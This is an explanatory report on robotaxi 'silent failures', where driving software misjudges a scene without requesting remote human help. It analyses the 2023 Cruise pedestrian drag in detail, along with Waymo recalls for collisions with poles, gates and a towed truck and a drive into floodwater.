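# Robotaxi failures that never triggered a request for human help

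## How a robotaxi asks for help, and what a silent failure is

A robotaxi is a taxi with nobody at the wheel. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving within an approved area and under approved conditions. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports about 3,000 cars in February 2026, and the recalls covered in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) suggest 4,488 by the end of November. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a rival service in San Francisco until a crash in October 2023 led regulators to suspend it.

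When a robotaxi's software cannot decide how to proceed, the car can send a question to a human in an operations centre. The car normally has to start the request, and it does so only if the software detects a problem. In a silent failure, the software misjudges the situation and detects nothing unusual, so the car drives on without asking for help.

Most of the evidence comes from four groups of incidents. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Waymo cars have hit poles, gates, chains and a truck being towed, and one drove into floodwater. In Austin, Texas, Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. In the autumn of 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

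### From sensors to steering

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021). It divides driving into subtasks: detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and controlling steering and speed.

The driving software repeats a chain of steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw measurements, which perception software groups into objects and labels by class, such as pedestrian, bus or plastic bag. Tracking software links the objects from one moment to the next to calculate their speed and direction. A prediction stage estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then picks a path and a speed that keep clear of those predicted positions, and the control stage turns the plan into steering and braking.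 Companies divide the work differently, but the planner still depends on the labels and forecasts it receives, so a wrong label can lead the car into a wall even if the planner works correctly.

Checks run alongside the chain. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which reconstructs the Cruise crash from outside investigators' reports, describes several in a single car. One component looked for imminent collisions, another detected and classified impacts, and a third put the car into a degraded mode when its wheels slipped. At the levels of automation that include robotaxis, SAE International makes the automated driving system responsible for monitoring its own performance, so the system has to detect its own failures.

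A help trigger is another check of this sort, a condition in the software that opens a request to a human. The standard definition comes from a best-practice document by an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023). The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) reproduces that definition, under which developers decide in advance which thresholds or situations will prompt a request. The software then has to recognise on the road that a threshold has been met or a situation has arisen, and it can do so only from the information its perception system provides.

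SAE International gives an example of the arrangement working. A car detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and stops. A remote human looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to go ahead.

In the opposite mistake, a lump of concrete lies in the lane and the perception software labels it an empty bag. The planner treats the object as harmless and picks a path straight over it. The software doesn't request help, because the trigger depends on the label and an empty bag doesn't meet any condition for a request.

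### Advice, driving and watching

A robotaxi's remote staff mostly don't drive the cars with a joystick or monitor them on a wall of screens, though people often picture them that way.

SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote human gives to a driverless car when it meets a situation it cannot manage. This assistance is "event-driven", and the automated driving system (ADS) keeps doing all of the driving. In remote driving, the human does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time. In continuous supervision, a person watches the system's performance and steps in when it acts wrongly. SAE International reserves the word "supervise" for the driver of a car with lesser automation, such as adaptive cruise control, so a driverless robotaxi has no supervisor in that sense. Under the stricter British vocabulary in BSI (2023), anyone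 who monitors the road remotely, ready for immediate safety-critical intervention, is a remote driver, even without touching a control.

Early in 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes specialists who respond to triggers from the company's driverless trucks but cannot steer them. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave a fuller account in Waymo's reply. He wrote that Waymo's agents advise only when the automated driving system (ADS) requests help, and do not passively monitor cars to spot trouble. Each agent takes a request from a shared pool, usually answers it within seconds, and returns to the pool for a request from another car. The tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, which the ADS may reject. Most requests lapse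 because the ADS resolves the question itself before anyone answers.

McNamara also said that a Waymo car sometimes requests advice even when the ADS could confidently proceed, as an extra layer of safety, and that Waymo does not intend requests to help with avoiding collisions in real time. A person who needs several seconds to look and reply cannot help prevent an impact half a second away.

Remote help isn't always advice given at the car's request. Tesla told the senator that it allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training. Passengers can also call for help, and the French Ministry for Transportation provides for interventions that the remote operator starts unprompted. Those interventions could help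 with silent failures because they don't depend on the car noticing a problem, but they require somebody to be watching. Waymo reported having about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

### The minimal risk condition

A car that cannot get an answer, or that cannot or should not continue its trip, tries to reach a stable, stopped state, usually called the minimal risk condition. It often does this with a pullover, leaving the traffic lane and stopping at the side of the road.

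Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition" need not have minimal risk in any objective sense, because SAE International's standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), asked whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane could qualify. Under the standard's wording, it can. Smith proposed distinguishing the stop that the automated driving system (ADS) can achieve in its present state from the stop that one should expect given the road and the rest of the vehicle. Suppose a deer strike destroys some sensors, and the car can no longer tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do. Smith still counts this as a failure of the ADS, though perhaps a forgivable one, because the shoulder was available and the car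 could still move.

SAE International names two triggers for the fallback: the car leaves the conditions its makers designed it for, or a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. A wrong label need not involve either, so the failure it causes can be silent. Koopman notes that investigators of the Cruise crash identified no hardware or software fault. He points instead to "functional insufficiencies", where every part works as built but the design isn't good enough for the situation, so the car has no fault to report. Even when a car does begin a pullover, it needs its perception to complete it, which is how the Cruise car came to drag someone while heading for a minimal risk condition.

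### The threshold rule

The simplest rule for requesting help fits on one line:

request help if P(failure | signals) > t

Here P(failure | signals) is the software's estimate of the probability that continuing will end badly, given all its sensor data and internal checks, and t is a threshold the developers choose. Real triggers are more complicated, but this rule shows where the problem arises.

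The threshold has to balance the delay and staff time a request takes, c, against the harm a failure causes, H. Let q be the chance that a human answer would prevent the failure. Asking is worthwhile when P × q × H exceeds c, so the threshold is t = c / (qH). In an invented example where a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a request and help works half the time, t is 0.002, so the car should ask whenever it estimates the risk of failure at more than one in 500.

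If the software puts the probability that the lump of concrete is an empty bag at 99.95%, its estimated probability of failure is 0.0005. That is a quarter of the threshold t, so the car doesn't ask for help. The true probability of hitting something solid is 1, but the rule compares only the software's estimate with t.

The software's estimates should be better, but even perfectly calibrated estimates would leave some failures silent. Suppose that of 10,000 scenes the software rates at a 0.0005 chance of failure, exactly five go wrong. The car asks for help in none of the 10,000, so all five failures are silent.

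Another possible fix is to lower the threshold so that cars ask more often, but the agents' time limits how far it can drop. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles in that time. If each request took an agent 30 seconds (an assumption, as Waymo has published no such figure), agents working without a pause could handle about one request every three miles. Requests that resolve themselves loosen the limit somewhat. Still, three miles of city street contain many parked vans and windblown bags, and with a threshold of one in 10,000, cars could ask about many of them. No threshold can separate the concrete from a real bag if both produce the same signals, so the car would ask about both or neither.

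Replies can slow when many cars ask for help at once, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they ask a human to confirm and wait for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, some cars stood at dark junctions, and within the hour the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Not all of these stops involved dead signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. As part of its response, Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the need for cars there to ask for help.

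The dead-signal request is triggered by a type of situation, so it can fire even when the car's estimate of risk is below the threshold. But the software must first recognise that the light is dead. Likewise, a trigger for school buses won't fire if the software has labelled the bus a lorry.

### What counts as a silent failure

A silent failure meets three conditions:

1. The ADS made an error. It misjudged what was there or what would happen next, or it chose a manoeuvre that the situation or the law ruled out.
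2. No help trigger fired before the harm or violation occurred.
3. Harm or a traffic violation did follow.

Koopman argued in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that the danger to safety comes from a car that should have called for help and is "driving confused without realizing it". Frequent calls, Koopman argued, may be a concern for a company's costs.

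The third condition is there for practical reasons. A car that labels concrete as a bag and happens to miss it has made the same error as one that hits it. These near misses probably outnumber the accidents, but hardly any of them leave a public trace.

Three other kinds of failure look similar to a bystander but have different remedies. In the first, the car requests help and gets the wrong answer. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote agent told a Waymo car that the school bus in front of it had no active signals. Better triggers would not have prevented this, because the car had already requested help. In the second, the connection opens too late, and the human joins while the harm is under way. This was partly the case in the Cruise crash, where remote staff connected when the car was already moving again. The third is a false alarm, in which the car stops and waits for advice it doesn't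 need, as some did at the dark junctions. A false alarm can block a street or a fire engine, but it isn't a silent failure, because the car has requested help.

### What recall reports leave out

Much of the public record on these failures consists of recalls. A recall is a formal report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle defects, in which a company declares a safety defect and its remedy. An ordinary car often has to go to a garage for the remedy, but a robotaxi usually gets a software update and may never leave the road. Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and one because they failed to stay stopped at police hand signals. The company had fixed one problem in software before it filed the notice, as Rivers reported, and was still working on a remedy for the other.

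Companies seldom state in a recall report whether the cars involved had asked for help. This omission is weak evidence that the cars didn't ask, because there is little reason to think a company would have mentioned a request. The report concerns a defect and its repair, and a company may consider a request irrelevant if it failed to prevent the incident.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their cars receive remote help. Markey also asked about every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential business information, but said it does not redact the narratives in the collision reports it sends to NHTSA. Those reports cover only collisions, so they would not include a car that drove past a school bus without hitting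 anything.

The Austin exchange is public because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate, looked into the incident. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the wording of the car's question and the agent's one-word reply. The camera showed only a car that stopped for the bus, waited for a while and then drove past. Without the investigation, the incident could easily have been recorded as a silent failure. Some of the other school bus cases, for which nobody has published an exchange or said whether there was one, may also have involved a request for help.

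## Cruise, October 2023: a collision the car misread

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its lane. It stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then set off again with her trapped underneath and dragged her some 20 feet. The car's software had detected the collision and recognized that it might have hit a person. But it misjudged where that person was, so the car began to pull over when it should have stayed still.

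The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version with California's utilities regulator, attached to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials. Exponent relied on data and documents that Cruise supplied, and Cruise blacked out much of the material on collision detection. Stanford CIS (2024) described Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman, whose timeline combines the two reports, recommends assuming that both show Cruise in the best possible light. The reports' many admissions therefore deserve more weight than their excuses.

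The woman survived. Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024).

### The crash second by second

Times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car's front bumper touched the pedestrian. Most come from Exponent. Koopman read a few speeds off Exponent's graphs and took the time of the remote connection from Quinn Emanuel.

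| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car's lidar picks up the pedestrian on the pavement, and the software labels her correctly |
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing; the car is doing about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's; the car is doing about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
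| −2.0 | The software drops her track, and afterwards recovers her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
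| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts to wheel slip |
| Within about 5 | Remote assistance connects |
| 5.8 | The software registers a malfunction and starts to bring the car to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan Sentra had been waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, which becomes 5th Street across Market Street. The Cruise car was in the right-hand lane and had no passengers. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards the crossing on the far side of the junction, and the pedestrian walked onto it against her signal.

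The pedestrian took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. The car's software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way before the car arrived, but the car gained about 8 mph while she was still in front of it. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California law that requires drivers to take due care near anyone on a crossing, and to slow down or take any other action needed for that person's safety. The acceleration also left less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman points out that if she had seen the Nissan coming, she might have run back into the Cruise car's path.

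Oncoming traffic blocked her way, so she stopped in the Nissan's lane. By then the Cruise car's software had forecast both her movements and the Nissan's, and together the forecasts indicated a collision. The software compared each forecast with the car's planned path and found no conflict, because neither the woman nor the Nissan seemed about to enter the car's lane. It did not check whether the two might hit each other. Exponent counts this failure to anticipate their collision as a contributing factor in the crash.

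The Nissan hit her without braking. She was on its bonnet and then its roof for 1.7 seconds as it swerved left and back to the right, and then she fell into the next lane. Tracking software has to match each new set of sensor readings to an object it has already found, and Cruise's could not do this reliably with a tumbling body. Some Cruise staff thought it was unrealistic to expect it to. Koopman replies that a person who has just been hit by a car a few feet away is probably still nearby, even if the tracker can't find her, and that the software did not account for this.

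The car eventually braked because its software had detected something in the road ahead, though it could not identify the object. The brake command came a quarter of a second before impact and slowed the car by half a mile per hour.

Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, just as she landed in the lane, would have avoided contact. But Exponent also concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the car needed to brake.

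The conclusion is more plausible for human drivers. According to the research Exponent cites, they typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from that speed takes a further 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A human who started reacting when the Nissan struck would probably have been too late. But a computer doesn't need two seconds to react, and the industry often offers this as a reason to trust its cars. Koopman complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard, comparing the car to a highly skilled robot when it accelerates towards someone on a crossing and to an ordinary human when it fails to brake.

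This first impact was over too quickly for a remote human to have made any difference. The drag, which lasted about seven seconds, resulted from a separate decision.

### How the car chose to pull over

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision detection subsystem that detects a collision and chooses how the driverless car responds. In many cases the car was to pull over out of traffic, and in others it was to stop and stay where it was.

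Cruise redacted the tables that matched collisions to responses, but the rest of Exponent's description gives the main steps:

1. The subsystem combines several streams of data from the car's software and hardware. When they exceed a threshold, which changes with the data, it registers a possible collision.
2. It puts the object into one of two groups. One holds motor vehicles and other large objects. The other holds small objects and vulnerable road users, meaning people who are not inside vehicles. Anything the software has failed to classify goes into this second group.
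3. It estimates which part of the car took the impact: the front, the rear, the left side or the right side.
4. It ranks the collision by the likelihood of injury and picks a stop to match. A severe collision leads to an emergency stop. A milder one can lead to what Cruise called an outermost lane stop, which is a pullover.

The software no longer had a reliable "pedestrian" label, but the second step still put the unknown object in the same group as people by default. Exponent therefore ruled out the lost label as a cause of the dragging.

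Some people understood the crash differently. Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, told a colleague that the main worry at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, was that the car had not distinguished a person from some other object underneath it. On Exponent's account, the car already treated the object as a person, so a better label alone would have changed nothing, and the car instead needed a more accurate estimate of the person's position.

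The third step, which determined the position, failed. The subsystem based the location of the impact on where the tracking software had placed the object immediately beforehand. The tracking depended on lidar, which barely detected the woman because she had landed face down just ahead of the car, where its body hid most of her from the sensors. Only one raised leg remained in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. With so little of her visible, the tracking software placed her beside the car. The subsystem therefore recorded a side impact, gave it a lower severity and chose the pullover.

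(How low she was at the moment of contact is open to some doubt. Cruise described her as on the ground, while Koopman, drawing on a remote operator's recollection, has her at least partly on the car's bonnet before it ran her over.)

Cruise redacted its reasons for treating side impacts as milder, but they are easy to guess. Someone knocked down by the side of a car is probably next to it, so driving forward slowly moves the car away from them. Someone knocked down by the front may be under the bumper. The rule makes sense if the car correctly detects which part of it hit the person. Here the car classified a frontal collision as a side impact, and the rule led to about the worst available choice.

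This was what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both a system and the check meant to catch its errors. The tracking software had been losing the pedestrian for two seconds, and the component that then had to work out what the car had hit, and where, relied on the same software. The weakness was also worst when the answer mattered most, because a person who has just been hit is likely to be close to the bumper, where the lidar detects objects poorly. Cruise acknowledged in the recall that the problem could recur when a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

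Section 1's rule for requesting help depends on the software estimating some chance that it is wrong. Exponent describes no such estimate for the side-impact finding, and no test of whether the track behind that finding was recent or reliable, though the redactions may hide either. The visible text describes a series of choices that led directly from a position to a manoeuvre.

### The lane that was already the right one

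A second error had to occur before the car moved. The manoeuvre it had selected, an outermost lane stop, is supposed to take the car to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, with only a bike lane to its right, behind a row of flexible posts. Exponent found that the car already met the manoeuvre's location requirement when it first stopped.

The software did not recognise this because its semantic map, a stored map with labelled features such as lanes and their edges, had the wrong label for the edge of the outermost lane. As a result, the software rejected an acceptable stopping place and looked for another.

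In its public summary of the findings, Cruise called the map error a contributing factor, not a leading cause. That ranking seems to understate the map error's role a little. If Exponent is right about the location requirement, a correct map label would probably have kept the car still even though it had misread the collision as a side impact. Correctly identifying a frontal impact would also have prevented the drag, despite the wrong label.

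The collision subsystem was still at fault, despite the map error. Maps of real streets will always contain some mistakes, and Koopman argues that any system that moves a car after a crash has to tolerate them. Even with a perfect map, the car would have driven on if it had been on a street with a free lane to the right.

### Legs in the camera, slip at the wheel

Nothing on the car was broken. Exponent records that the car had requested a recalibration of its right front camera early that morning, and that technicians had cleaned the sensors and completed the tests before noon. The car also had plenty of evidence that something was badly wrong, some of which was available before the car started moving again.

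The wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but it never classified or tracked them. When the left front wheel ran over her, the anti-lock brakes reacted and the car recorded a jolt at that wheel. By its first stop, the car had also registered a collision with an object it treated as a person and lost track of a pedestrian who had been a few feet away.

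The car's sensors picked up more evidence once it was moving. At 3.8 seconds the traction control system reacted because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion. Koopman estimates from Exponent's graph that the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 20 mph, while the car never exceeded 7.7 mph. The left rear wheel was turning out of step with the other three, and a camera image from about this time shows the woman's leg around it. At 5.8 seconds the accumulated mismatch put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, and it began to stop.

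Cruise's software continuously checked the car's critical systems for malfunctions and, when it found one, assigned the car one of five levels of "degraded state" according to how well it could still drive. At the first level, the car finished its shift. At the second, it finished its trip and returned for repair. At the third, it pulled over to the side of the road. At the fourth, it slowed gradually to a stop, avoiding high-risk places such as junctions. At the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane.

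According to the software engineer Dan Luu's detailed notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, the car's internal systems flagged a failed wheel speed sensor. The sensor was working correctly, and its reading was odd because a trapped person had interfered with the wheel.

The mistaken diagnosis was still lucky for her. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since Cruise's cars would otherwise travel up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a safe place to pull over. Koopman counts the degraded state among the things that went right, but questions Exponent's statement that it triggered an immediate stop. He matches it to the level at which a car slows gradually, and the car took another three seconds to stop. If the fault had ranked one level lower, the prescribed response would have been to pull over, which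 the car was already doing.

The clues went to components with narrower functions. The anti-lock brakes and traction control managed grip, and the malfunction checks looked for failed parts. The collision subsystem had classified the impact from positions recorded before it happened, and Exponent describes nothing that revised this classification as new evidence came in. A human driver who had just seen a pedestrian disappear in front of the car and then felt a bump would easily combine these clues and know not to drive on, even without a clear view of her. Exponent likewise concluded that an alert driver would have been aware of some sort of impact and would have investigated before continuing. In an interview with Michigan Public (2023), Koopman said that a driver's first task is to find out where the pedestrian is.

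### Connected, but not consulted

Within seconds of the impact, the Cruise car sent a three-second video to the company's remote assistance centre in Arizona, and within about five seconds staff there had a live connection. But the car had started moving again 1.83 seconds after impact, without waiting for them.

Public accounts seem to conflict on when remote assistance connected. According to Mathews, the car had already recorded a side collision and begun to pull over by the time the clip reached the agents' screens. In a message transcribed by Luu, Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote the morning after the collision that the car had moved one or two vehicle lengths before remote assistance connected. Two weeks later, DMV officials asked whether remote assistance was connected when the car moved forward with the woman underneath, and whether the car had made that decision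 by itself. Cruise answered yes to both.

Koopman's reconstruction fits most of this. In it, the car set off first, and the connection opened while the car was still dragging the pedestrian. This order also matches one remote operator's recollection, in an interview, that the car was "already pulling over to the side". If this order is right, West's version and the answer to the DMV each describe part of the same few seconds.

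Cruise employees gave a different explanation in notes they made on 3 October while preparing for a meeting with regulators. They wrote that remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision, for which the car was designed to pull over. If that were why the car moved, the error would have been human, but the timing makes this very unlikely. Nobody in Arizona could have watched the crash, judged its severity and replied in the 1.83 seconds before the car set off, and Cruise told the DMV that remote staff gave their input only after the final stop.

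This case counts as "no request" only in a narrow sense, because the collision did prompt contact with remote assistance. The public record does not say whether the car sent the agents a question or only an alert, but the pullover did not depend on an answer. The error that mattered, misreading the collision as a side impact, did not itself trigger a request for help before the drag began, so the drag was a silent failure in that sense. There was also no passenger in the car to raise the alarm.

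Koopman thinks the car should have stayed still until a human had looked, and that it should have needed at least an override from remote staff to move again. It had recent evidence that someone nearby had probably been hit and that its tracking had then lost her. The car was already connecting to remote staff, so the wait would have been short. Koopman adds that a safety driver in the car could also have intervened, and that Cruise had probably stopped using safety drivers too early.

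The more damaging part of this criticism concerns the design. The software cautiously treated every unclassified object as a possible person and braked. Yet after hitting such an object, it let the car drive on unprompted if the impact seemed to be at the side. Koopman calls this a poor approach to system-level safety. Better tracking would make the wrong choice rarer, but the car would still decide alone whether to drive away from someone it might have knocked down.

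In its recall report, Cruise described the pullover as a way to reduce safety risks and disruption after a collision. Vogt wrote in October 2023 that the car had tried to pull over to avoid causing further road safety problems. A car stopped in a traffic lane at night is a hazard. Such stops had also caused friction between Cruise and San Francisco. Mathews recounts that officials there had complained repeatedly about disabled Cruise cars blocking traffic, and Koopman suspects that this pressure helped shape the design.

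After a scrape between two cars, most drivers would move to the side, and other drivers would want them to. Cruise's point is a good argument for having a pullover at all, but it does little to justify starting one a twentieth of a second after stopping. Waiting for remote staff would have held up traffic on 5th Street for only seconds, unless they then chose to keep the car there, presumably for a reason. Pulling over that night had no traffic benefit to weigh against the risk, because the car was already as far over as the manoeuvre required.

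### Recall 23E-086 and the question of rarity

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should ground its fleet until it had a rapid fix for detecting pedestrians close to or underneath its cars. Vogt and West decided against it, citing the fleet's overall safety record. Quinn Emanuel reports that Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event, an "edge case".

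The crash did require an unlikely combination of circumstances: a pedestrian on the crossing against the signal, a driver who hit her without braking, an impact that threw her into the next lane, a body position that hid her from the lidar, and a mislabelled map. But a person low on the ground in front of the car would be enough to trigger the defect, and people can end up there by tripping or falling off a bicycle.

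Cruise staff spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations. On 26 October, the company concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average, and it stopped its driverless service the same day. The DMV had suspended Cruise's California permits two days earlier, partly because of what the company had told officials about the crash.

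On 2 November Cruise filed the recall (NHTSA 23E-086). It covered 950 automated driving systems, all of them affected, with software dating back to October 2021. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem. Cruise said that the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, and that the company would install it in its driverless fleet before resuming service.

The filing leaves out how the update achieved this. The update might have improved the car's estimate of where an impact occurred, or it might have made the car stay put after a wider range of collisions. With only a better estimate, the car would still act alone when the estimate was wrong, whereas staying put more often would make some of those errors harmless.

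Cruise estimated that such a collision would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If the estimate is right and these collisions happen at random, the chance of at least one in that distance was between 5% and 39%. The crash of 2 October was no great surprise if the chance was near 39%, but if it was near 5%, the crash was either fairly bad luck or a sign that the estimate was too optimistic. Cruise didn't publish the calculation behind the range, so outsiders cannot tell which end is more plausible.

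A rare event, such as the collision Vogt called an edge case, also happens more often as a fleet grows. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars share this defect, but at the four million miles they drive each week, a defect of that frequency would cause such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks, or about two to 21 times a year.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation that January, gives a rough idea of the wider pattern. Investigators analysed 2,759 reports from Cruise about how its cars avoided pedestrians and behaved after collisions, and 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five ended in a collision, three with injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. Quinn Emanuel had described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in Cruise's five million miles, but the two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving. NHTSA closed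 the case because of the recall. By then Cruise had ceased operations and none of its automated driving systems remained on public roads.

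## Waymo collisions with poles, gates and a towed truck, and a drive into floodwater

The Cruise car sensed a pedestrian and then misjudged where she was. Waymo's cars have made comparable errors about simpler things, such as a utility pole, a closed gate and a flooded road. Waymo issued four recalls over these errors between February 2024 and May 2026. No one was injured in the incidents that led to the recalls.

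A car may hit an obstacle because it never sensed the obstacle. It may also sense the obstacle but misjudge what it is, how it will move or how much harm a collision would do. Or it may judge the obstacle correctly but do too little to avoid it, for example by slowing when it should stop.

Whether the car could have requested help depends on which of these errors it made. If the software hasn't sensed an object, the object can't trigger a request. If it has misjudged the object, its help triggers will probably rely on the same misjudgement. If the car under-reacts, it already has the information a trigger would need, so its designers could have programmed it to request help.

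| Recall | Filed | Cars covered | What happened | Where Waymo placed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24E-013 | February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck behind a tow truck | Predicting the pickup's motion |
| 24E-049 | June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | Rating the harm of hitting it, along with a gap in the map |
| 25E-034 | May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains and gates 16 times | Detecting the barrier or responding to it |
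| 26E-026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | A car drove into floodwater | Responding to the water |

The third column shows the number of cars with the affected software, which was roughly the whole driverless fleet at the time. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) treats the latest figure as the first public count of Waymo's American fleet.

### The Phoenix pole and its damage score

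On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alleyway, causing some damage to the car. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with NHTSA, attributes the defect partly to perception software that gave such objects "a low damage score".

Waymo did not define this score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would cause. A driverless car needs some such estimate because streets are full of things it can safely touch, such as leaves, overhanging twigs and plastic bags. If it braked hard for all of them, it would make little progress, and other drivers would run into the back of it.

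Planning software commonly gives each possible path a cost and picks the cheapest. Waymo hasn't published its formula, but a much simplified version might look like this:

path cost = delay and inconvenience + (chance of contact × damage score)

Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 10 to stopping in the middle of an alley, where the car would block it, and 2 to stopping at the side, where the car would certainly hit a pole. The planner then adds a damage score for the collision. If that score is 1,000, the side path totals 1,002 and the planner rejects it. If the score is 1, the side path totals only 3, so the planner steers the car into the pole even though its arithmetic is correct.

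Waymo listed four conditions, all of which had to hold for a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. An edge on the map would have marked the pole's position as out of bounds, whatever its damage score.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path. A car driving straight down an alley may never come near one, but a pullover takes the car towards the side, where poles tend to be.
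4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided. If there had been a dustbin beside the pole, the car might have steered around both.

The condition about nearby objects means that a car could miss a pole only because it was avoiding something else, such as a dustbin. Its driving record would then look the same as that of a car that had rated the pole correctly. The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022. If the scoring error is that old, Waymo's cars may have driven past poles for two years without anything revealing it.

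The low score also explains why the car would have had no reason to ask for help. Section 1 put the threshold for a request at t = c / (qH), the penalty for asking divided by the harm an answer could be expected to prevent. If the software rates hitting the pole as only as bad as making a request, H equals c. If help still works half the time, t then rises from 0.002 to 2. No probability can exceed 1, so the car would not ask even if it were certain of hitting the pole.

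The lump of concrete in Section 1 did not trigger a request for help because the software underestimated the chance of a harmful collision. With the pole, the software underestimated how much harm the contact would do, so it could have predicted the contact perfectly and still not requested help.

Waymo did not say whether the software had recognised the pole as a pole. It may have done so but given poles in general too low a score, or it may have mistaken the pole for something soft, such as a bush, and given it a reasonable score for a bush. The first error would be more worrying because it could affect every pole in the city, but it would also be easier to catch. A simple consistency check could flag any object labelled as a permanent fixture but rated as harmless to hit. The check would miss a pole labelled as a bush, because a low score is consistent with that label.

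Waymo updated both the software and the map, and every affected car had both updates by 6 June. Waymo's report doesn't mention remote assistance, so the public record doesn't show whether the car asked for help. It seems unlikely that it did if the low score was why it kept going.

### Gates, chains and the competent driver

NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo eight days before the pole crash. The agency's announcement, *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), lists 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, with no injuries. Some cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles, and others had driven in opposing lanes or entered construction zones. By 23 May the agency had expanded the list to 31 incidents, including the Phoenix pole crash, for which it cited an online video.

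NHTSA complained to Waymo that day, in a letter titled *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". This is a reasonable standard for judging the outcome, because other people on the road need a car not to hit things, whatever the technical reason. But it doesn't identify which part of the software failed. An object obvious to a person may be hard for a car's sensors to detect, or the car may detect it clearly and misjudge it.

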